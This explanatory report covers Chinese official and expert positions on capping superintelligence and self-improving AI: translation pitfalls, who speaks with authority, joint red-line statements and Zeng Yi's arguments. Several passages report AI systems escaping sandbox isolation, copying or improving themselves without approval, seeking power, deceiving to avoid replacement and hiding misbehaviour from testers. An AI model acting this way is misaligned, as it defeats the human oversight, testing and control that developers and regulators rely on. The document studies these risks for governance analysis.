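# Chinese official and expert positions on limiting superintelligence and self-improving AI

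## The terms, and who speaks for China on AI

China and the United States build most of the world's leading AI systems, and scientists, officials and companies in both countries are debating whether the most advanced AI should have an upper limit. The Chinese government wants to spread AI through industry, services and public administration under a national programme called AI Plus (人工智能+). Since 2024, its regulators have also planned for the possibility that a future AI system escapes human control. These two commitments raise the question of whether Beijing could accept a limit on superintelligence and self-improving AI while leaving ordinary commercial AI free. The answer depends on terms that do not translate cleanly between Chinese and English, and on which Chinese speakers' statements one counts as evidence.

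### The terms

Superintelligence is AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Chinese writers call it 超级智能 or 超级人工智能. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used the word in roughly this sense when he wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning a system roughly as capable as a human across most tasks. A limit set between the two would still allow AI as capable as the people who build it.

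Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. According to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*, a Chinese group published a preprint in September 2026 that sorts systems by how far they direct their own development. At the lower levels, humans mostly control the work. Higher up, the system finds its own weaknesses and chooses remedies, and at the top it also improves its own method of improvement. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, doubted that the experiments so far point towards the top of that scale, because systems that get better through feedback have existed for decades. A ban on all such systems would cover much of machine learning, so a workable limit would have to specify a level of autonomy.

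If the loop ran fast enough, it would lead to an intelligence explosion, the mathematician I. J. Good's phrase for machine intelligence rapidly surpassing human intelligence (Telling the Future, *Is This the Singularity?*). The usual Chinese translations are 智能爆发 and 智能爆炸. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* that some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 to mean a looser and much less alarming "intelligence burst".

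Loss of control (失控) is a state in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar definition, in which the system operates outside effective human control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. In February 2026 the report judged that existing systems lacked the full set of abilities this would require. *AI会否失控毁灭人类？*, an explainer in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, repeats the report's definition and distinguishes loss of control from smaller failures. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke out of their isolation and into the platform Hugging Face. The explainer treats this as a serious breach, but much less dangerous than a system that holds resources for the long term and blocks human intervention.

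A red line is a behaviour or capability that signatories say no AI system should have. Chinese and Western scientists drafted a *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. A ceiling is an agreed upper limit on AI capability or self-improvement, with everything below it left free. Anybody can sign a red line, but a ceiling needs parties with power over the laboratories and some form of verification, meaning a way for each party to check that the other is keeping the agreement. A red line against unauthorised self-copying could apply to a fairly weak model, whereas a ceiling would stop a very strong model however well it behaved.

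### Two traps of wording

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, so its translation decides whether a state document calls for human-level machines or for useful software. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that readers could safely take the government's use of the term in 2017 as general-purpose AI, but can no longer do so. Her evidence is that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 lists AGI and general-purpose large models (通用大模型) as separate items, presumably because the drafters meant different things by them. The inference is sound, but it doesn't show how the drafters pictured AGI, so even a correct translation can mislead. Qian finds that many Chinese scientists imagine a machine that perceives and acts in the physical world, while American laboratories mostly imagine software that writes better software. Hannas, Chang and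 Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, likewise describe China's top state-funded institutes as exploring alternative routes to AGI.

The absence of a term can also mislead. Qian points to Chinese laboratories whose publications never use the term "recursive self-improvement", although most specialists would recognise their work as an attempt at it. How often "AGI" or "self-improvement" appears in Chinese documents is therefore a poor measure of what anyone in China is building.

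The other trap is more recent and comes from the United States. On 22 September 2026, Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the US government would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence" and that he hoped other countries would follow. Xi Jinping was in Washington that week. The White House then announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term and that the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

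The Chinese account of the same meeting includes no such agreement. *【ＡＩ】美國將「人工智能」改稱「超級智能」，中國外交部：尊重有關提法*, a report by the Hong Kong financial news service etnet, sets the two texts side by side, and the Chinese one calls the new body a China–US dialogue on artificial intelligence. Asked about the discrepancy on 26 September, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that China attached importance to the US position and respected the American choice of term, which falls short of adopting it, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Trump had written that Xi "seemed to like" the name. The ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, according to *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, an AFP report in The Straits Times.

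Translation adds to the confusion. The ministry's Chinese text, reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *外交部：关于人工智能表述问题，中方重视美方立场也尊重美方提法*, renders the American term as 超级智能, the word Chinese scientists use for superintelligence. An English report in the Party-run Global Times, *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, also writes the American term as "superintelligence". A reader who saw only one of these texts could easily conclude that the two presidents had opened talks on superintelligence, when the talks concern AI in general.

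An agreement on "super intelligence" is therefore not an agreement on superintelligence. The mismatch could also make a treaty too broad. A text that limited "super intelligence" in the American sense would, read literally, limit every chatbot and factory vision system in China, the very systems the AI Plus programme is meant to multiply. Negotiators who wanted a limit would have to define the capability they meant instead of relying on the term.

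### Who speaks, and with what authority

The Communist Party leadership, above all Xi, ranks highest among those who speak for China on AI. It directs the ministries, and officials repeat Xi's phrases in their own documents. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. He made the same point to Trump at the White House on 24 September, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为"超级智能"，而非"人工智能* (2026). Such statements carry great authority but leave others to work out which systems they cover, what controls are needed and who is responsible.

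The State Council, China's cabinet, turns policy direction into national plans and administrative regulations that bind ministries, provinces and companies. If a ceiling on AI ever became domestic policy, it would probably take the form of a State Council regulation or a law of the National People's Congress.

The authority of *Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth"), the Party's theory journal, is harder to judge. It has no legal force, but Party officials read it as a guide to the current line. In November 2026 it carried an article warning that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. But jacquesthibs also allows that readers may take it as the journal's own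 view and not a shift in policy. An article's authority also depends on its byline. *Qiushi* prints articles by individual officials, such as *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), whose author heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. An article like that has the authority of the institute and the approval of the editors, but less authority than a statement by the Central Committee.

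Below the State Council, each ministry or regulator has authority in its own field. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online services, including generative AI, and also serves as the office of a Party commission. An AI safety framework was published under its guidance in 2024, followed by an expanded version in 2025. Both are technical guidance and carry no penalties. The Foreign Ministry is the best source for what China has agreed to abroad, and its Coordinator for AI Affairs is Sun Xiaobo. But it does not regulate laboratories, and its statements are addressed mainly to foreign governments.

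The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, uses "AI risk" in yet another sense. Its minister, Chen Yixin, listed six risks in September 2026 in the magazine *China Cyberspace* (中國網信), and HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises them. They are hostile forces using deepfakes to spread political rumours, American models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber making attacks on Chinese infrastructure cheaper, careless users leaking data to foreign AI services, technological monopoly by unnamed states, laws that lag behind the technology, and the transformation of war. None of the six headings is about AI escaping its developers' control, and Chen's call for stronger AI security is chiefly a call for defence against people. Analysis published by the ministry's think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), shows what the security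 establishment is thinking about but does not commit the ministry to any position.

State-linked scientists come next, and their official status is deliberately left vague. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, studied the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It gives a platform to Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, to Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and to Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but the exact relationship is unclear, and the association showed few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing models. Singer and colleagues add that academics in China are often the main conduit for policy ideas.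 Qian gives the example of Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, who briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi in April 2025. Scientists' opinions can therefore reach the top leadership, though outsiders cannot tell in advance which ones will.

Companies have the least authority over policy, but they know most directly what their laboratories are doing. They also have a commercial interest in promoting their work. The head of the AI company Z.ai, for example, described his route to AGI in an interview shortly before the firm's stock market listing, and Qian concedes that sceptics may dismiss it as hype.

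The significance of the claim that AI could escape human control and threaten human survival depends on who makes it. Versions of it have already appeared in international warnings about extinction signed by senior Chinese scientists, in an expert commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website explaining the 2025 framework, and in *Qiushi* in 2026. From Andrew Yao, the claim is an expert's judgement that no office has to act on. A company might mean it sincerely, and might also be advertising how powerful its product is. The website commentary is evidence that the regulator is content for people to read its framework that way, although the framework's own text remains the official one. A Foreign Ministry envoy would be making the claim partly as a bargaining position. Publication in *Qiushi* makes it safe for other officials to repeat. If Xi made it at a Politburo session, ministries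 would start writing it into their plans. A State Council regulation that defined the forbidden system and set a penalty would turn the warning into a legal ban.

### Naming a risk, and accepting a limit

The content of a statement matters as much as its source. Foreign commentary on China tends to conflate four different positions: naming a risk, calling for control, calling for a slowdown, and accepting a binding limit.

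Naming a risk means saying that something bad could happen. The 2024 framework does this when it says that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, and that this cannot be ruled out. The November 2026 *Qiushi* article also only names a risk, because despite its strong language it does not call for anyone to slow down.

Calling for control goes further, since it means calling for human oversight. Examples are Xi's remark in Shanghai and the principle of "preventing loss of control" in the 2025 framework. A government can hold this position while building AI as fast as it can, by spending more on monitoring, shutdown mechanisms and human approval of important decisions. Such remarks neither call for a ban on superintelligence nor rule one out, though Western readers who want a ban tend to read one into them.

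A call for a slowdown asks developers to delay, pause or give up some line of work. In an explicit American example reported by Common Dreams, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". She is also demanding a binding limit, which is different from accepting one. Scientists and legislators can ask for a limit, but only a body with power over the laboratories can accept one, by publishing a text under its own name that commits it to a defined threshold.

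That last condition excludes much of what is offered as evidence. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the two had agreed to "some joint guardrails" on AI. jacquesthibs points out that China's own record of the meeting is short and gives little further detail. An American report of Chinese consent, like this one or the one about "super intelligence" two months earlier, is not a substitute for a Chinese document. An agreement would also need American consent. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

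Governments need not adopt these positions in a fixed order. A state could reject a general slowdown because it wants the growth that AI brings, and still accept a limit on one kind of system that it does not want to build or fears a rival will build first. So neither Chinese enthusiasm for commercial AI nor Chinese talk of human control is by itself evidence of whether China would accept a ceiling.

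## Joint statements signed by Chinese scientists

Between May 2023 and April 2026, senior Chinese scientists signed at least eight joint texts with foreign colleagues about the dangers of advanced AI. The texts range from a single sentence about extinction to a call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Some scientists who signed the milder texts did not sign the stronger ones.

### Extinction and shutdown, 2023

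The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Chinese signatories include Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua and Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute also signed. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but the center lists no counterpart from a Chinese laboratory. The statement does not specify how AI would cause extinction, who should act or what they should do, so signing it does not commit anyone to a view on superintelligence.

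The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) went much further. At these meetings, Chinese and Western scientists talk for a few days and then sign a consensus statement. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang founded the series with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The first meeting was in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from Russell's research group, includes the statement in Chinese and English.

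The signatories asked governments to require registration of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies, to monitor large data centres and to require independent audits. They also wanted developers to be obliged to shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with every copy of it. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, both during training and before release, that the system would not cross those lines. The statement did not specify the red lines.

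The Chinese version is slightly stronger than the English. It states that AI will (将) pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades, where the English has "may pose". In English, developers should demonstrate safety "to regulators' satisfaction", while in Chinese they must do so to obtain regulators' approval (批准), which comes close to a licensing system. Four people from Chinese institutions signed: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, who chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre.

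### The Beijing red lines, March 2024

The group met again in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with BAAI as co-host, and this time drew up a list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five entries, which its signatories called non-exhaustive:

- An AI must not "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance".
- No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
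- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

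The entry on copying and improvement is the most relevant to a limit on AI capabilities. It explicitly covers exact copies and also "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so an AI that trains its own successor falls under it even if it never changes its own code. The entry restricts what a system is able to do, so a model that could do this unaided would cross the line even if it had never done so. Because the wording requires both human approval and human assistance, on a strict reading a laboratory would still be in breach if it approved a fully automated research loop and then left it running.

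But the same wording allows AI to design better AI, round after round, as long as people approve and help, and it sets no limit on how capable the result may be. The signatories did not say whether approval should come from an engineer, a company board or a regulator, or how much help counts as assistance. They warned that the risks could grow greatly as machines approach or surpass human intelligence, but they also asked for institutions to govern AGI development "safely and inclusively", which assumes that development will continue.

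The enforcement proposals would require more of Beijing than the red lines would. Governments would register models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability. An international audit would determine whether each country's rules met a global standard, and countries whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets. Developers would bear the burden of proof, which they could meet through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. China could ban unauthorised self-copying by AI under its own law without consulting other countries, but the audit would give foreigners a say over Chinese regulation.

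According to the official list in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, thirteen people from Chinese institutions signed, about half the total. The four who had signed at Ditchley did so again, joined by Xue Lan, Fu Ying, BAAI's chairman Huang Tiejun and director Wang Zhongyuan, and Yang Yaodong, who leads an alignment laboratory at Peking University. The other four came from business: Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai); Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI safety company RealAI; and the investor Edward Tian.

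### Venice, Shanghai and the Global Call

In Venice in September 2024, the group discussed how to enforce such lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed that frontier developers prove to their own governments that their systems will not cross lines such as the Beijing ones. An international body could later set verification standards, again with market access as the incentive. The statement also called for emergency agreements between states and more money for safety and verification research. The signatories wrote that AI was bringing the world closer to a point where it "meets and surpasses human intelligence", a passage reprinted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. None of their main proposals would limit AI capability.

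Fewer people from Chinese companies signed. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed instead of its chief executive. Nobody from ByteDance or RealAI signed, but two researchers from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory did. Both published records place Ya-Qin Zhang at the meeting, but they differ on whether he signed. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, lists him as a Venice signatory, but the official list under the statement omits him.

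The fourth meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, was about deception. The signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked governments to require evaluations, adversarial testing, and monitoring before and after release. They also asked for research into systems that are safe by design, and for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. According to the organisers' summary, these red lines would cover actions that AI must never take. The Beijing entry on self-improvement had covered what AI is able to do, which is stricter but harder to observe from outside a laboratory.

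Fifteen people from Chinese institutions signed the statement in Shanghai, including Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI company StepFun. Two others, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state institute whose head wrote in *Qiushi*. Zeng Yi is not on the list, and neither is Zhou Bowen, who attended the meeting and whose Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted it.

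The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage, appeared two months later at the opening of the United Nations General Assembly. Its signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan signed as individuals, and BAAI, Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Z.ai signed as organisations.

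The deadline is firm, but the signatories left open what governments should agree on. The organisers give examples of possible limits without endorsing any, and warn that the examples may not reflect every signatory's view. One would ban systems capable of replicating or "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers credit this example to the consensus among Chinese and American scientists, but it is looser than the statement the scientists signed in Beijing. It allows small improvements, and because it drops the Beijing statement's reference to human "assistance", a laboratory could authorise an automated loop and take no further part in it. Superintelligence is not among the examples.

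### The Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, launched the much blunter *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

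The prohibition could not be lifted without both scientific consensus and public support. The wider field would have to agree in advance that the work would be safe, so a laboratory's own assurances would not be enough. Even if scientists agreed on a safe method, the prohibition would stand if the public still objected.

The signatories set no date and appointed nobody to judge whether either condition had been met. As evidence of public opinion, the organisers cited an American poll in which 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. They did not say how to establish the consent of people in China, where the Party would presumably claim to speak for them.

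The statement demands less than a pause on all AI, since its prohibition applies only to systems above a level of capability that no product on sale had reached. The launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's website now dates to the following March, gives the aim as controllable tools for health, energy and education "rather than slowing down AI development". In the same release, Stuart Russell said the proposal was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

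By comparison, the institute's open letter of March 2023 on giant AI experiments asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then the strongest public model, for at least six months. That would have stopped the next generation of ordinary commercial models. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against superintelligence, records in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) that Zeng Yi signed the letter.

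Of all the joint texts, the October 2025 statement comes closest to asking for a ceiling on AI capability, but it has none of the mechanisms in the IDAIS statements, such as registration, audits or verification. The threshold is also inconsistent. The statement's preamble describes systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin uses "most", which would cover weaker systems. The statement does not restrict self-improvement below the threshold, although fast enough self-improvement could carry a permitted system past it before anyone noticed.

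By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition. The institute's release quotes or names dozens of signatories, none of them Chinese. *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily, names Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang as signatories. It is unconfirmed whether Zeng Yi and Xue Lan signed, and their support for red lines a month earlier is not evidence that they support a prohibition.

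### London, April 2026

The declaration from the fifth IDAIS meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, focused instead on attacks that people carry out with AI (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). The signatories warned that, on current trends, non-state groups with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse was not far behind. They asked states to recognise a common threat, protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and build the capacity to evaluate them.

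This account mentions loss of control only as one of the later challenges for which the cyber threat should serve as a warning, and it doesn't mention self-improvement. Tsinghua names Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang as signatories. Both had reportedly backed a prohibition on superintelligence six months earlier, and the request in this statement is much more modest. The statement's main subject, attacks by people, is also closer to the worries of China's Ministry of State Security.

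### Who signed, and who did not

Five people account for much of the Chinese participation in these texts. "Not listed" below means the name is not among the signatories the organisers display.

| Text | Andrew Yao | Ya-Qin Zhang | Zeng Yi | Xue Lan | Fu Ying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Not listed | Signed | Signed | Not listed | Not listed |
| IDAIS Ditchley, October 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not listed | Not listed |
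| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | Signed | Records disagree | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | Signed | Signed | Not listed | Signed | Signed |
| Global Call, September 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Reported | Reported | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
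| IDAIS London, April 2026 | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Four of the five work at Tsinghua, which trains much of China's technical elite. Yao is dean of its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of AI, and Xi has praised his scientific work in a public letter. Zhang is founding dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research. Xue Lan is dean of Schwarzman College and the Institute for AI International Governance. Singer and colleagues record that he also chaired the science ministry advisory body whose 2021 ethical norms called for AI always to remain under human control. Fu Ying runs Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which holds long-running talks with American think tanks. The fifth, Zeng Yi, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, heads the Beijing safety institute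 and sits on a national committee on AI governance.

No serving Chinese government official signed any of the four IDAIS statements from Ditchley to Shanghai. Officials can sign, as Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, did in Venice. Fu Ying had left government before the dialogues began, and Xue Lan advises the State Council from outside. Wei Kai and Hu Naying are the closest to being officials, since their institute belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They signed a text on testing, monitoring and verifiable red lines.

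Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent, the largest Chinese developers, appears on those four lists either. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, met the scientists in Beijing in 2024 but did not sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent were, however, among the seventeen firms that made safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance under the industry ministry's guidance. Z.ai is the only Chinese developer that has regularly supported the international texts.

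### How the signatories got an institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) gave several of these people an institutional base, which the joint statements could not provide. Singer and colleagues trace the association's origins to November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes and some Chinese experts began to want a counterpart. At BAAI's annual conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in reply to Max Tegmark. The following month, the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, adopted the goal of creating a system for supervising AI safety, without specifying which dangers it meant.

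Institutions in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role, several websites claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute, and Zeng Yi announced a network of his own. The official body appeared in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan's governance institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose dean is Yao, hosted the event. The body is a network of existing organisations, so the government did not have to choose between the competitors. Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and an industry ministry centre for industrial development. People from all of these except the last have signed at least one IDAIS statement.

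In mid-2025 the association had a telephone number and address at Tsinghua, but apparently no staff or budget of its own. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name puts development first. Singer and colleagues suspect that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning body, may have been its government sponsor, but could not confirm this.

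### What a signature is evidence of

There is good evidence that the state tolerates these signatures. A government-backed academy co-hosted the Beijing meeting, and a state-backed laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai one. Zhang's institute publicised the Venice appeal on its website (Tsinghua University, *Western and Chinese scientists*, 2024) and carried the London one in Chinese (Tsinghua University, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). On 30 April 2026 Xue Lan and Zeng Yi warned of existential risks from AI at a public meeting on Capitol Hill convened by Senator Bernie Sanders, which Tsinghua University (2026) also reported. Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials, so such publicity would be unlikely if the leadership objected to the message.

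The evidence that the scientists have a channel into government is weaker. After both the Beijing and Shanghai signings, they took their proposals to senior Chinese officials. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the organisers' account of a private meeting and does not name the officials.

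The wording of CnAISDA's launch document is better evidence that a demand from a scientists' statement reached this body, which claims government support. The scientists' 2024 Beijing statement called for governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Eleven months later, the launch document called for the international community to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". Its Chinese version is even closer to the scientists' wording, with "distribution and operation" (分发和运营).

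The launch document leaves out the Beijing statement's specific limits. It asks scientists and governments to build a consensus on red lines, but it lists none and does not mention self-improvement. The English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version mentions only early warning (预警), without thresholds. Yao's and Xue Lan's institutes hosted the launch, and both men had signed the Beijing statement, so the overlap between the two documents suggests that they or their colleagues helped write the association's paper. It does not show that a ministry agreed with it. Singer and colleagues judge that the government's support came mainly from wanting to join global discussions, and in June 2025 they found that the association had not yet changed domestic policy on testing frontier models.

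The call to prohibit superintelligence has weaker ties to the Chinese state than the IDAIS texts do. An American organisation ran the campaign, and the two Chinese scientists reported to have signed the statement hold university posts. Signing does not seem to have harmed either of them. In June 2026 Tsinghua was still presenting Yao as dean of two of its schools and advertising his work on AI safety. This suggests that a prominent Chinese scientist can back a prohibition without losing his position, but it doesn't show whether anyone in government agrees with him.

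## What individual Chinese experts argue, and what surveys show

The joint texts record what their signatories could agree on but omit most of the reasoning. Zeng Yi explained his own reasoning at length on 9 January 2026, in a dialogue with Peng Fei, a commentator at People's Daily, the Party's official newspaper. The headline was *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"). Peng began by describing the October 2025 statement as a call to postpone (暂缓) superintelligence, a milder word than the "prohibition" in the English text. Zeng did not dispute this description or say whether he had signed the statement.

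### Zeng Yi's case for putting safety first

Zeng considers AGI and superintelligence different in kind. He describes AGI as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence and has many uses. Superintelligence, in his view, would exceed people in every respect and come close to being alive. He infers that it would develop its own consciousness and that humans would struggle to understand it, let alone control it. This distinction lets him welcome AGI while fearing superintelligence, which fits the priorities of a Party that is promoting AI in every industry.

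As evidence from existing systems, Zeng cites findings that mainstream language models used deception to preserve themselves when they faced replacement, and that models hid misbehaviour when they realised they were being tested. He asks what people should expect from superintelligence if 通用人工智能 already behaves like this. He had just defined that term as near-human AI but here applies it to today's chatbots, so it is unclear throughout his argument whether the term means AGI or general-purpose AI.

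Peng objected that earlier technological revolutions had also caused trouble, and that societies had adapted as the technology matured and the rules caught up. Zeng replied that no earlier tool could think independently and outdo its makers. Zeng argued that even a small gap between a superintelligence's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe once its abilities magnified the error, and that the system would also learn from the many examples of bad human behaviour in its internet training data. A government that waited for accidents before regulating would therefore, in Zeng's view, be too late.

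He therefore argues that safety must be the "first principle" (第一性原理) of superintelligence. Developers should build it in so deeply that nobody can remove it, and they should not weaken it to protect performance. He thinks repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation can deal with privacy leaks and disinformation. He doubts that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the preferred ones, would work on a superintelligence. He would prefer a system that develops moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself. He also wants an international body with real power to act, and concludes that it is better to slow down slightly than to rush humanity into a danger it cannot escape.

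Zeng's claim about consciousness is his weakest premise. A system could outperform people at every task without being aware of anything, and his worry about control doesn't depend on the claim, so including it makes his argument needlessly easy to attack. His evidence about deception also counts against his remedy for short-term risks, because a model that hides misbehaviour during tests can pass an evaluation. To the extent that a machine forms its own morality, humans have stopped directing it.

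He opposes the "blind" development of superintelligence where there are no rules, which leaves room for development under rules. He doesn't define a threshold or propose a ban. "Slightly" may understate what his argument requires. In a briefing to the UN Security Council, which MIRI quotes, he said that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that doing so might take decades.

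In February 2026 China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, printed excerpts from Zeng's text under a headline advising that slow is better than sorry (*Superintelligence development* (2026)). The editors left out the passage on models that deceive their testers, which was the only experimental evidence in the argument. They also changed who bears the main duty. In Chinese, Zeng says that all states must prevent reckless development, "especially developed countries that hold advanced technology" (尤其是掌握先进技术的发达国家). The English refers to "countries with advanced AI technologies". Beijing classes China as a developing country, so a reader of the Chinese could think the greater duty falls on the United States, while a reader of the English would include China.

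Zeng was blunter at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026. According to the news site Guancha (2026), he said that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed, because people had not yet found a way to stop it exploiting human weaknesses. He added that nobody would ever build a mathematically safe AI, so people should never let AI make their decisions for them. The Beijing red-lines statement that he signed in 2024 had offered mathematical proof as one way for developers to show that a system was safe. If he is now right, no developer can supply such a proof, and requiring certainty before superintelligence is built amounts to a permanent ban. But his claim applies to all AI, including a hospital scheduling program, so to justify treating superintelligence differently he needs the January argument about how much damage an error could do.

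### Deception and automated research

Andrew Yao has said, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." MIRI traces the remark to a South China Morning Post report of June 2025, and adds that Yao called for attention to existential risks. If models become more deceptive as they become more capable, regulators will learn less from testing them. That would be a reason to stop development before the tests become unreliable, which is close to an argument for a ceiling on capability. Yao doesn't go that far in this remark, and nobody can measure whether a model is "sufficiently intelligent." Zeng's examples also suggest that there is no clear boundary, since experimenters have already caught current models deceiving people.

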